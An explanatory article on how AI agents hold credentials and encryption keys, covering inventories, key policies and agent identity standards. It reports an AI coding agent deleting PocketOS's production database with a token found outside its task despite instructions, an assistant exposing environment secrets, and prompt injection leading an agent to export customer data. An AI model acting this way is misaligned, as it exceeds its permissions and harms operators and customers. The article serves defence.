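# Who holds the keys when AI agents manage credentials and encryption

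## What it means to hold a key

Key custody is practical control over the passwords, tokens and encryption keys that a computer system runs on. Administrators used to have nearly all of this control, with help from scripts they had written. Organisations now also give it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no approval of each step. An agent that runs servers has to log in to them, and one that protects data has to encrypt it, so these agents routinely create, store, use and replace keys. In some arrangements, no person can read, recover or revoke the keys an agent holds. An organisation can drift into such an arrangement without noticing, because its systems work normally until the agent stops.

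### Agents and their credentials

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as ordinary software joined to one or more language models. The model plans, a memory stores what the agent has learned and done, and tools, which are functions such as reading a file or sending an email, connect the agent to the outside world. An agent told to update a file works out the steps, calls a file-reading tool, generates the new content and calls a file-writing tool. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does.

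Most useful tools require a login. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes agents using secret keys or tokens to prove their identity to services and to one another. A credential is anything that proves a right of access. A password is a string that a service checks against its own record. An API key serves the same purpose for a program. The service issues a long random string, and the program sends it with each request. A bearer token works for whoever presents it and usually expires after minutes or hours. Most API keys are also bearer credentials, but they do not expire. A certificate is a public document in which a certification authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular name. The owner proves this with a matching private key, which is kept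 secret.

An encryption key turns readable data into unreadable data and back, rather than granting access as a credential does. A service can reset a forgotten password, but nobody can reset a lost encryption key, because decrypting the data requires that exact value. A "secret" is any credential or encryption key whose value must stay hidden.

AI agents usually receive poor credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for hardware-based agent logins, puts today's agents at the bottom of the scale because they use bearer secrets that anyone can copy and that give far too much access. People proposing a new system have some reason to exaggerate the flaws of current ones, but Kim and colleagues found much the same in a survey of 128 papers. They report that many frameworks for building agents guide developers to leave API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are plain-text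 settings that a running program can read.

### Encryption, and keys that encrypt keys

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who can encrypt with the key can also decrypt. The usual cipher, AES, often uses a 256-bit (32-byte) key, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try. Symmetric encryption is fast, so it suits disks and databases. Delivering the key is harder, because every party that needs the data needs a copy, and each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

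Public-key encryption uses a pair of mathematically related keys. Anyone may know the public key, and knowing it does not help them work out the private one. A sender encrypts data with the public key, and only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign data with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, advises that the private key should stay under the owner's sole control. This rule is sound, but it needs reconsidering when the owner is an agent. Losing a key used only for signing does little harm, because people can revoke the certificate and issue another, but losing a decryption key can make the data permanently unreadable.

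Envelope encryption lets an operator encrypt a large database quickly with a master key that never leaves a key-management service. The operator encrypts the data with a data key, then encrypts that data key with the master key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the procedure.

1. Generate a fresh data key on the machine that has the data.
2. Encrypt the data with it.
3. Send the data key, and only the data key, to the key-management service, which encrypts ("wraps") it under the master key.
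4. Store the wrapped data key next to the encrypted data, and keep no plain copy in storage.

The operator encrypts the data M with a data key D, producing C = Encrypt(D, M). The service encrypts D with the master key K, producing W = Encrypt(K, D), and the operator stores C and W together. When the operator needs to read the data, the service recovers the data key, D = Decrypt(K, W), and the operator's machine then recovers the data, M = Decrypt(D, C). *Generate data keys*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a variant in which the service makes the data key itself and returns two copies, one plain and one encrypted with K.

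Changing the master key then takes little computation, because the operator re-encrypts only the short wrapped keys, not the terabytes of data. An operator can wrap the master key under another key, and that one under another, but as AWS points out, a key at the top must exist in plaintext so that the keys and data beneath it can be decrypted.

That top key belongs in a hardware security module, a hardened device that generates keys and computes with them inside its own casing. AWS keeps its customers' master keys in such modules, and they never leave unencrypted. A key-management service adds permissions and a network connection to the modules. A program sends in data and gets back the result, but never the key. A secrets manager, by contrast, releases the secret itself to whoever has written permission. Masaryk University's *Secrets Management In a Software Development Lifecycle* defines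 the manager's job as storing and distributing secrets such as passwords, API keys and certificates. In Google Cloud, people with the right permission can view a secret stored in the secrets manager, but nobody can view or export a key in the key-management service.

The difference determines what access an operator can revoke. An agent that reads a secret from a secrets manager has a copy, and changing its permissions later doesn't remove that copy. An agent that uses a master key must send the service a request each time, so the operator can refuse the next one. Data keys, like secrets, leave the service unencrypted, so an agent that has kept one can still decrypt the data encrypted with it after losing all access to the master key.

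### Five powers over a key

"Holding" a key is too coarse a word for any of this. Custody divides into five powers:

- **Read:** see the key's value, and therefore copy it.
- **Use:** encrypt, decrypt, sign or log in with it.
- **Replace:** put a new key in its place, which administrators call rotation when they plan it.
- **Grant:** decide who else has any of the powers.
- **Destroy:** make the key useless for good, by erasing an encryption key or revoking a credential.

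Destroying is more work than it sounds. Barker and Barker count every copy, including those in backups, in archives and on paper.

AWS's key-management service separates these powers in its permissions. In the version of AWS's *Default key policy* that its web console creates, "key users" may encrypt, decrypt and generate data keys. "Key administrators" may rotate the key, rewrite its policy and schedule its deletion, but may not encrypt or decrypt with it. Neither group can read the key itself. However, AWS warns that an administrator who can rewrite the policy can add the missing permission to it. An audit of who can use a key should therefore include anyone who can grant that permission.

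An agent can have one power without the others. It can rotate a master key whose value it will never see. It can have permission to delete a key that it cannot decrypt with, which is an odd thing to give a program but easy to do in a broad clean-up role. With an API key in its settings, it can read and use the key, yet have no way of issuing a new one. Even a password can work without the model reading it. Kim and colleagues describe Skyvern, an agent for browsing the web, in which ordinary software spots one-time passwords, swaps them for placeholders before the text reaches the model's provider, and restores the real value only in the login form. (The software finds them by pattern-matching, and it misses other kinds of credential.)

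When AWS holds a key, nobody has any permission over it until a policy explicitly grants that permission. This applies even to the key's creator and to the account's root user, the owner's login, which normally has full access to the account.

### How custody fails

A key is lost when no usable copy of it remains. At AWS, a single deletion can cause this, and the data encrypted under the key then becomes unrecoverable. AWS therefore imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which an administrator can cancel the deletion. It also suggests disabling a key instead when there is doubt about deleting it, because disabling is reversible. If the key is part of a public-key pair, people who downloaded the public key get no notice of the deletion and can go on encrypting messages that nobody can decrypt.

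Theft means that someone without a right to the key obtains it. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes theft to keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly. Misuse means that a rightful holder does the wrong thing with the key's power. In one of the directorate's scenarios, an operator gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both, passing every permission check.

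Lockout is the loss of access by people who are entitled to it, even though the key still exists and may work for someone else. Criminals cause it deliberately when they encrypt other people's data for ransom, as in the JADEPUFFER case, but a company can also lock itself out. A spare copy of a key protects against loss and lockout but gives a thief a second target. Split keys, which several holders must combine their shares to rebuild, reduce this trade-off but don't eliminate it.

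An agent has sole custody of a key when it can use the key and no person can recover, replace or revoke it. At that point the data is intact and the service runs, so none of the four failures has happened yet. But if the agent fails or loses the key, the operator is locked out, and if the agent misuses the key, nobody can stop it.

An agent can gain sole custody of a key by accident. Suppose it is told to back up a database, sensibly encrypts the backup with a password it generates, and keeps the password only in its working notes. The agent has sole custody of the password until the session ends, after which the password is lost and nobody can decrypt the backup.

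Configuration is a second route. When a program creates an AWS key without specifying a policy, the default gives the whole account power over the key, so people can still gain access. An agent that writes its own policy may list only itself. To keep people from locking themselves out, AWS checks that whoever creates a key can also change its policy later, but if the agent is the creator, a policy that lists only the agent passes this check. Such a policy may even look like good practice, since security advice favours narrow permissions.

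A designer can also give an agent sole custody of a key on purpose. Kim and colleagues list trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor, among the places to manage an agent's credentials. A designer could generate a key inside one and let only the agent's program use it, so that no employee could steal the key or be forced to give it up. The motive is respectable, but the design also removes every person who could help when the program fails.

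### A booking company and its agent

An invented hotel-booking company has 40 staff, one encrypted customer database, 60 secrets and one agent that runs its servers. The secrets include the database password, API keys for the payment and email services, and certificates for the website. Companies normally have more secrets than people, and 60 is if anything low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that service accounts, keys, tokens and other non-human identities outnumber people many times over and are governed less well.

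The database is stored on an encrypted disk at AWS. The agent created the master key and wrote the key's policy, which lists only the agent's own identity. The powers over that key are as follows.

| Party | Read | Use | Replace | Grant | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Database server | No | No, it works with a data key | No | No | No |
| IT manager | No | No | No | No | No |
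| Director, with the root login | No | No | No | No | No |
| Other 38 staff | No | No | No | No | No |
| AWS support desk | No | No | No | On request | No |

If the agent had kept the default policy, the director's row would match the agent's. As it is, the staff have one indirect route to the key. The IT manager administers the company's logins, so they can act on the key by taking over the agent's identity.

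Suppose the director has the agent switched off tonight. The website keeps taking bookings because, as AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains, the server's hardware received the disk's data key when the disk was attached and keeps it until the disk is detached. When someone detaches the disk, perhaps for maintenance weeks later, the hardware drops the data key. Reattaching the disk then requires the master key, which nobody left has permission to use, and by then few people will think of the agent as the cause.

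The consequences depend on how the IT manager switched the agent off. If the manager only stopped the program, its identity still exists, and the manager can take it over and add people to the key's policy. If the manager also deleted the identity, as a thorough offboarding procedure would require, the key becomes what AWS calls unmanageable, and the company has to ask AWS support for access. If the agent had instead created the master key on the company's own server, the company would have no support desk to ask for access.

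Anyone with the database password can also copy the customer records to safety while the disk is attached, because the database returns query results in plain text. This is no longer possible once the disk is detached. The database password is one of the 60 secrets, and the agent may have written its permissions too.

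## Finding the credentials agents already have

The booking company's director could switch the agent off without knowing that the customer database depended on it, because nobody had written down which keys the agent held. An inventory is a written record of every credential and encryption key an agent can reach, what each one can do, and who can take it away. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, reduces the task in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) to asking which non-human identities exist, who owns them and what they can access.

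An operator that already runs agents can answer those questions in this order.

1. List the agents, including any that employees have built inside business applications.
2. Search every machine, code repository and account those agents use.
3. Get each issuing service's own list of live keys and compare it with the search results.
4. Record each secret's owner, real authority, expiry, copies, and who can revoke it.
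5. Test the authority of every secret that could do damage.

Agents are hard to count. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built in customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's credentials and bypass the usual controls on devices and logins. Such an agent may have no credential of its own, so the operator has to look through the application's list of automations. The issuing services' lists also matter, because a master key that never leaves AWS will not turn up in any file.

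Ordinary scanning software should do the searching, because an AI agent could create new copies of the secrets it finds. *Claude Code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files* (2026) points out that if a language model reads a secrets file, the contents go to the company that runs the model. (A .env file is a plain-text file in which developers keep a program's settings.) A researcher known as Cerblab found that xAI's coding tool sent the contents of a .env file to xAI unredacted, once in the conversation with the model and again in an archive of the session (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*).

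### Where secrets collect

Tool-server settings are a good place to start. A tool server is a program that gives an agent access to an outside service, such as a database or a chat system, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024. The server needs a credential for that service. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that most servers get it from a command-line argument or an environment variable, which the agent's application often fills in from a configuration file. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab did this. Netwrix, a security vendor, shows one such file containing both a Slack token and a production database password. It also warns that a code editor's settings-sync feature can upload these files automatically, so the search has to include the sync account.

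Agents can easily read environment variables, because a program normally inherits them from whatever started it. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant, unable to find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. The assistant admitted leaking production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system after reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. An agent's admission is weak evidence, and the article's tags name AI Scout, a NordLayer product. *AI Scout* (Foroudian, 2026) describes it as a tool for monitoring staff use of AI, including coding agents, so NordLayer gains from stories like this one. Still, the inventory should list every variable an agent can read, whether or not its task needs it.

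Saved command approvals are a newer place to find credentials. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before it runs an unfamiliar command. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that choosing "allow always" saves the exact command, including any key in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Some developers then publish the folder with that file in it. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), Lakera scanned about 46,500 published software packages and found the file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files held live credentials.

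The security firm Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for the same problem. *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that it found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 repositories. *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 1,122 in the local settings file and 1,160 in code history, a shared settings file and saved agent transcripts. About 250 are unaccounted for. On InfoQ's figures, a search of the local settings file alone would miss at least half of the credentials. Lakera and Apiiro both sell security products for AI systems, but the files they searched are public, so anyone can check them.

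Code history needs its own search because version control keeps old versions of every file, so a key deleted from the current version remains in earlier ones. Private repositories need searching too. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6% of public ones. It also traced 28% of its customers' incidents entirely to places outside code, such as Slack messages and support tickets, while only 4% involved both code and outside sources. Logs can also contain keys if a program records its requests in full. An agent's transcript may contain any file the agent opened and any command it ran.

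Defenders can look for credentials in the same places that malware does. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes malware that searches more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, including the standard locations for AWS credentials and server login keys.

### What to record

The owner should be a named person who can decide whether the secret is still needed, not a team or the agent. Expiry is the date the issuing service will stop accepting the secret, and for most API keys the entry is "never".

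Finding every copy of a credential takes the most work. In a 2025 attack called Shai-Hulud 2, malware collected secrets from thousands of computers. GitGuardian later analysed the data taken from 6,943 of them and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, which a search of staff laptops would miss. The malware did not reach agents' memory folders, so the real number of copies was probably higher.

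The inventory should store a fingerprint of each secret instead of the secret itself, so that anyone who steals the inventory doesn't also get the credentials. The scanner computes the fingerprint as a keyed hash, a short string that depends on both the secret and a separate key. Copies of the same secret get the same fingerprint, so they can still be matched. An ordinary hash, which uses no key, is adequate for a long random secret, but a thief could use it to test guesses at a short password.

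For each secret, the inventory should name someone who could revoke it right away without the agent's help. If that column is empty or lists only the agent, the agent may have sole custody of the secret.

### The PocketOS deletion

A secret's label describes its intended use, but the issuing service may let the secret be used for much more, and the owner may not know.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it hosted its database with a company called Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

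In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, describes how an agent ran into a credential mismatch while doing a routine task in staging, the test version of the system. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk. It found the API token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains and did not know it could do anything else. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds without any request for confirmation.

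Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were lost too. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. In a reply that the post calls a confession, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken an instruction against destructive commands. The reply is fair evidence of what the instructions were, since Crane confirms that they matched Cursor's rules and the project's own. But a language model asked to explain itself generates a plausible explanation from the text in front of it, so the reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The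 request to Railway, which both companies published, is much better evidence of the cause.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agreeing that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, but disagreeing with the founder, Crane, about how Railway's tokens work. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, plus a separate login system with finer permissions for outside applications. The token the agent found covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that the setup process did not make it obvious which token to choose.

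The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Railway's three kinds of token differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions none that limits its holder to one kind of action, such as managing domains. Even a token limited to the production project might still have allowed the deletion of the database.

Abdelwahab states that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard, Abdelwahab explains, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that the restoration was apparently complete. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before the recovery, so the post's account of the losses is no longer accurate. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database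 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss and omits the recovery.

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company has since extended this to requests from programs. The undo period does not cover everything an agent might delete. In a later thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same help and was told that the cases were very different, because the agent at PocketOS had deleted the volume itself.

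PocketOS is a well-documented case, but Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from another security vendor, counts 188 in which agents did damage with no attacker involved.

### Testing what a secret can do

The first check is to look up a token's permissions at the service that issued it. An inventory copied from labels would have listed the PocketOS token as "custom domains", which would not have worried any reviewer. Its permissions would have shown access to the whole account, though a hurried reader might not have realised that this included deleting disks.

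To confirm whether a secret can delete a particular kind of resource, the tester can create a worthless one of the same kind and try to delete it with the secret. At PocketOS, an empty volume in the same account would have been enough. A person should type in the identifier of the resource to delete, because a wrong one could delete something in use. If the secret works only on live systems, this is the only practical test, and it is best done when the service is quiet and someone has checked the backups.

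Software can handle the simpler job of checking whether a secret still works. The newsletter tl;dr sec lists Kingfisher, from the database company MongoDB, and secrets-ninja, which runs its tests in the user's browser so that no outside service collects the keys. A secret that fails the check may still be a risk, since a password for an internal database, for example, may work only from inside the company's network. GitGuardian has about 1.3 million secrets that it cannot test automatically, and it rates 17,000 of them critical using its own risk scores.

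### What the leak counts measure

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Its software looks for known key formats, uses machine learning to spot passwords and other secrets with no fixed format, and filters out likely false alarms. The company reran its improved filter on data back to 2021 to make the years comparable. GitGuardian sells protection against these leaks, and only its own evaluation supports the filter's reported precision of about 99%.

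The 34% rise in leaked secrets is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because public commits grew by 42.7% over the same period and secrets per commit fell slightly. Across the year, 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But the Claude Code commits were about twice as long for much of the year, and by December their leak rate roughly matched that of commits written by people alone.

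GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in tool-server configuration files, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when tested. The rest will include expired keys and keys the company could not test, so 2,117 is a minimum. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, many of which tell users to paste a key straight into the file.

Finding a leaked secret achieves little until someone revokes it, and many still work years later. GitGuardian retested credentials that had leaked in public and worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. This result depends much less on the company's judgement, since a service either accepts a key or refuses it, although some of the keys may open nothing of value. Sonar cites a much shorter delay from Verizon, a median of 94 days to fix a leaked secret in a public repository, but that figure may cover only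 leaks that were fixed.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examines the credentials that tool servers require. Skverer's employer, Astrix, collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README file, which gives instructions for users. About 30% were not real tool servers. Of the rest, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on long-lived API keys or access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password. Among the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

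These percentages are rough. The model could not identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers, and Skverer concedes that it probably misjudged whether some needed credentials. A README shows what the developer recommends, which may differ from what users do. Astrix published the study together with a free tool that fetches keys from a secrets manager, and it sells a product that issues short-lived credentials to agents. But Netwrix cites a similar finding from another security vendor, Trend Micro, that 48% of 19,402 tool servers recommended storing credentials in plain text.

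### Five secrets at the booking company

The booking company's IT manager starts with five of the 60 secrets. A scanner searches the servers, code history, staff chat and agent's transcripts. The manager then downloads the key lists from AWS and the other services.

| Secret | Owner | Label | Real authority | Expires | Copies found | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | IT manager | "Booking site" | Reads, changes and deletes every table | Never | Secrets manager, tool-server settings, two transcripts | IT manager |
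| Payment API key | Finance lead | "Card payments" | Takes payments and issues refunds | Never | Secrets manager, environment variable, old commit | Finance lead |
| Email API key | None, its creator has left | "Newsletter" | Sends any email in the company's name | Never | Saved-approvals file, chat message | Nobody at present |
| Website's private key | IT manager | "www" | Proves the identity of all the company's web addresses | In 41 days, with its certificate | Web server, server backup | IT manager or agent |
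| Database master key | None | "db" | Unconfirmed, AWS refused access to the policy | Never | None outside AWS | Agent |

The manager tested the database password by creating an empty table and deleting it. He or she tested the payment key by booking a room with a personal card and using the key to refund the money. The website's private key didn't need a test like these because its certificate lists the addresses it covers.

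The scanner did not find the master key, which appeared only in AWS's list. When the manager tried to open the key's policy, AWS denied access. This is the most important result in the table because it is the first warning staff have had that they do not control the key.

The email key is more urgent because anyone who can read the old chat message can use the key to email customers from the company's account. The former employee opened that account with a work address, so the manager can reactivate the mailbox, reset the account's password and revoke the key the same afternoon.

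The payment company's log shows that every refund last month used the payment key. But the website and the agent both use that key, so nobody can tell from the log or the inventory which of them issued a particular refund.

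## Giving each agent its own identity

If the booking company's agent had its own identity, the payment company's log could show which refunds the agent had issued. An identity is a name that other systems can check, backed by credentials that nobody else uses. Many operators instead let the agent log in as a member of staff, so the log records the agent's actions under the name of someone who may have had no part in them.

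### What a borrowed login hides

Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an agent that uses an employee's token to reach the company's customer records. The agent reads a web page containing instructions to export the customer list and follows them as if they came from its user, an attack called prompt injection. The security log then shows an employee with the right permissions running an export at two in the morning, and no field records that a program ran it.

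The employee cannot prove that the agent exported the list, and a dishonest employee could export it and blame the agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that shared credentials undermine non-repudiation, the assurance that nobody can credibly deny an action they took. Banks and hospitals depend on that assurance. An agent that runs under a person's account on that person's computer causes the same problem, even if nobody gave it a password.

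A borrowed login is also hard to revoke. The IT manager can't lock out the agent without locking out the employee, and when the employee leaves, someone will be tempted to leave the old account open so the agent keeps working.

Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, according to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest lend them people's credentials.

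### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization determines whether that requester may do what it asks. Delegation passes authority from one party to another, so a service that receives a delegated request must consider both the party that gave the authority and the party using it.

At the booking company, a clerk's login authenticates the clerk. The company's rules authorize clerks to change bookings but not to issue refunds. A clerk who asks the agent to change a booking is delegating that task, and the delegation should not give the agent the power to issue refunds.

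A service can know which software sent a request, what the agent is authorized to do, or who authorized it, without knowing the other two. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) points out that knowing which software sent a request reveals little about whether to allow it. A service can also confirm an agent's authority without learning who gave it, just as a cinema ticket shows a right to a seat without naming the holder.

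### One request, from a clerk to the database

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see someone's calendar. An authorization server checks who the user is and what the user has agreed to, then issues an access token that the app sends with each request. The token is often a short signed text with named fields for the server that issued it (issuer), the user (subject), the service that should accept it (audience), what it permits (scope), and when it expires.

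An ordinary access token has no field to identify an agent acting on the user's behalf. Token exchange, an OAuth extension published in January 2020, adds one, called the actor. A program sends the authorization server two tokens, one for the person and one for itself, and gets back a single token that identifies the person as the subject and the program as the actor.

Suppose a clerk asks the company's agent to move a guest's stay from Friday to Saturday. The company has put a gateway, a small program that checks requests, in front of the database, so the agent no longer needs the database password.

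1. The clerk logs in, and the company's login service issues a token that the agent accepts.
2. The agent obtains a token of its own from a server that identifies programs.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the login service and asks for one addressed to the gateway. The login service checks that this agent may act for clerks, then issues it.
4. The gateway checks the new token's signature, audience, scope and expiry, makes the change, and logs both names.

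| Token | Issuer | Subject | Actor | Audience | Permits | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's | Login service | Clerk | None | Agent | Giving the agent tasks | 1 hour |
| Agent's | Program identity server | Agent | None | Login service | Asking for an exchange | 5 minutes |
| Exchanged | Login service | Clerk | Agent | Database gateway | Changing bookings | 5 minutes |

If the agent could send the clerk's token straight to the gateway, the log would show the clerk making the change alone. The audience field prevents this if the gateway checks it. The database's log still doesn't identify the clerk or the agent, because the gateway makes every connection under its own login. An investigator therefore needs the gateway's log, which the agent should not be able to edit.

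When the agent acts on no particular person's behalf, such as when it installs patches on a schedule, the token should name the agent as subject and leave the actor empty. Putting the IT manager's name in the token because a token seems to need a person would recreate the borrowed login.

The fix for the refunds is simple. The payment company accepts only API keys, so the finance lead requests a second key and gives it to the agent alone.

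### How the other standards work

If the agent proved its identity in step 2 with a stored password, the company would again have to protect a long-lived secret. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs (or "workloads"), avoids this by checking where a program runs and how it started. An administrator first registers a description, such as "the program from this software image, under this system account". When the agent asks for an identity, a helper program on the same machine gets the agent's details from the operating system and compares them with the description. If they match, the identity server issues a certificate or token containing the agent's name. In SPIRE, the usual software for this, certificates last an hour by default and tokens five minutes, and the agent can get new ones automatically. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE the most mature option for authentication,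 but SPIFFE does not decide what a program may do. Anyone who can edit the registered descriptions can make another program pass as the agent, so the inventory should list those people too.

When an employee connects an agent to another company's software, such as an accounting service, the employee normally approves the connection on that company's own screen, and the employer may never know. The identity-assertion grant, or ID-JAG, routes the request through the employer's login service. The agent presents proof of the employee's login and asks for an assertion, a signed statement addressed to the accounting company. The login service checks the employer's policy before issuing one. The agent sends the assertion to the accounting company's authorization server, which verifies the signature and issues its own access token. The employer can therefore refuse new connections in one place, but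 an access token already issued works until it expires or someone revokes it.

Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, so a thief who copies one can use it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties a token to a private key. The agent generates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the agent signs a small proof containing the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The service checks the proof against the fingerprint, so a copied token doesn't work without the private key. The private key can be stored in hardware that prevents it from being copied. But DPoP doesn't protect against prompt injection, because an agent tricked into making a harmful request signs it with its own key.

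The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tool servers, uses OAuth for servers reached over the web. The agent's application finds the authorization server that the tool server trusts, sends the user there to approve access, and receives a token meant for that tool server. The tool server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass the agent's token on to another service. A tool server on the user's own machine usually takes its credentials from the environment instead, which is how so many keys ended up in the settings files that GitGuardian searched. The protocol also lets a task pause to request more information from the user. NIST warns that an agent could collect a password this way and go back to impersonating its user. Under the protocol, developers are not supposed to request sensitive information this way.

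Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) remove the central issuer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the holder creates a DID from a public key and proves ownership by signing with the private key. Anyone can look up the DID, often on a blockchain, and find a document listing its public keys. A DID proves only that the same key holder has come back. Facts about the holder come in verifiable credentials, which are claims signed by an issuer, such as "the booking company operates this agent". The agent stores the credential, and a service checks the signature without contacting the issuer.

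| Standard | Who issues the identity | How long it lasts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | An authorization server | Usually minutes or hours | Published in 2012, in wide use |
| Token exchange | An authorization server, in return for other tokens | Set by the server, usually short | Published in 2020, rare in agent systems according to Darinor |
| ID-JAG | The employer's login service | Minutes, then the agent trades it for an access token | Emerging, according to NIST |
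| SPIFFE | The operator's identity server | An hour or less by default in SPIRE | In production use |
| DPoP | Nobody, the agent makes a key and the server ties a token to it | One request per proof | Published in 2023 |
| Model Context Protocol | Nobody, it relies on an OAuth server | As long as the OAuth token | In wide use, built on a draft of OAuth 2.1 |
| Decentralized identifier | Its own controller | Until the controller retires it | Web standard since 2022 |
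| Verifiable credential | Any party that others trust | Until the issuer's expiry date or revocation | Web standard, version 2.0 in 2025 |

### NIST's concept paper and what followed

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products, is planning a project on how these standards apply to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described the idea in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and took comments until 2 April.

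The concept paper consists mostly of questions. It asks which facts an agent's identity should include, whether they should stay fixed or change with each task, and whether an identity should belong to particular hardware, software or an organisation. It also asks how operators should issue, update and revoke keys. Other questions include how to set minimal permissions for a program whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to tie an agent's actions to a person's approval, and how to limit the harm after a prompt injection.

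Its first phase covers only agents inside an organisation, where the operator can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, but not decentralized identifiers or verifiable credentials.

Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. NIST's separate request for information about agent security also drew filings on identity. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus in those filings that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Many of the filers it names, including Okta and Cloudflare, sell identity or security services, so their support for new agent identities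 is unsurprising.

NIST has published several things since. The August post, drawn partly from the comments, argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating them. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they advise US agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. On 27 October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed with the series' second post. The centre has also released a summary of the comments, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, invites feedback on a rolling basis. (The "SI" is for super intelligence, which replaces "AI" on the page.)

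The concept paper promised a practice guide with working examples, but in November Galluzzo's abstract still described the project as planned. For now, an operator setting up agents has to choose among the standards without that guide.

### Company identities or decentralized ones

The main argument for company-issued identities is control. The operator can add agents to the login service it already uses for staff, and an administrator can then see every agent and disable any of them in one place. Most of the necessary technology also exists already. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 whitepaper, concludes that today's frameworks handle simple agent scenarios.

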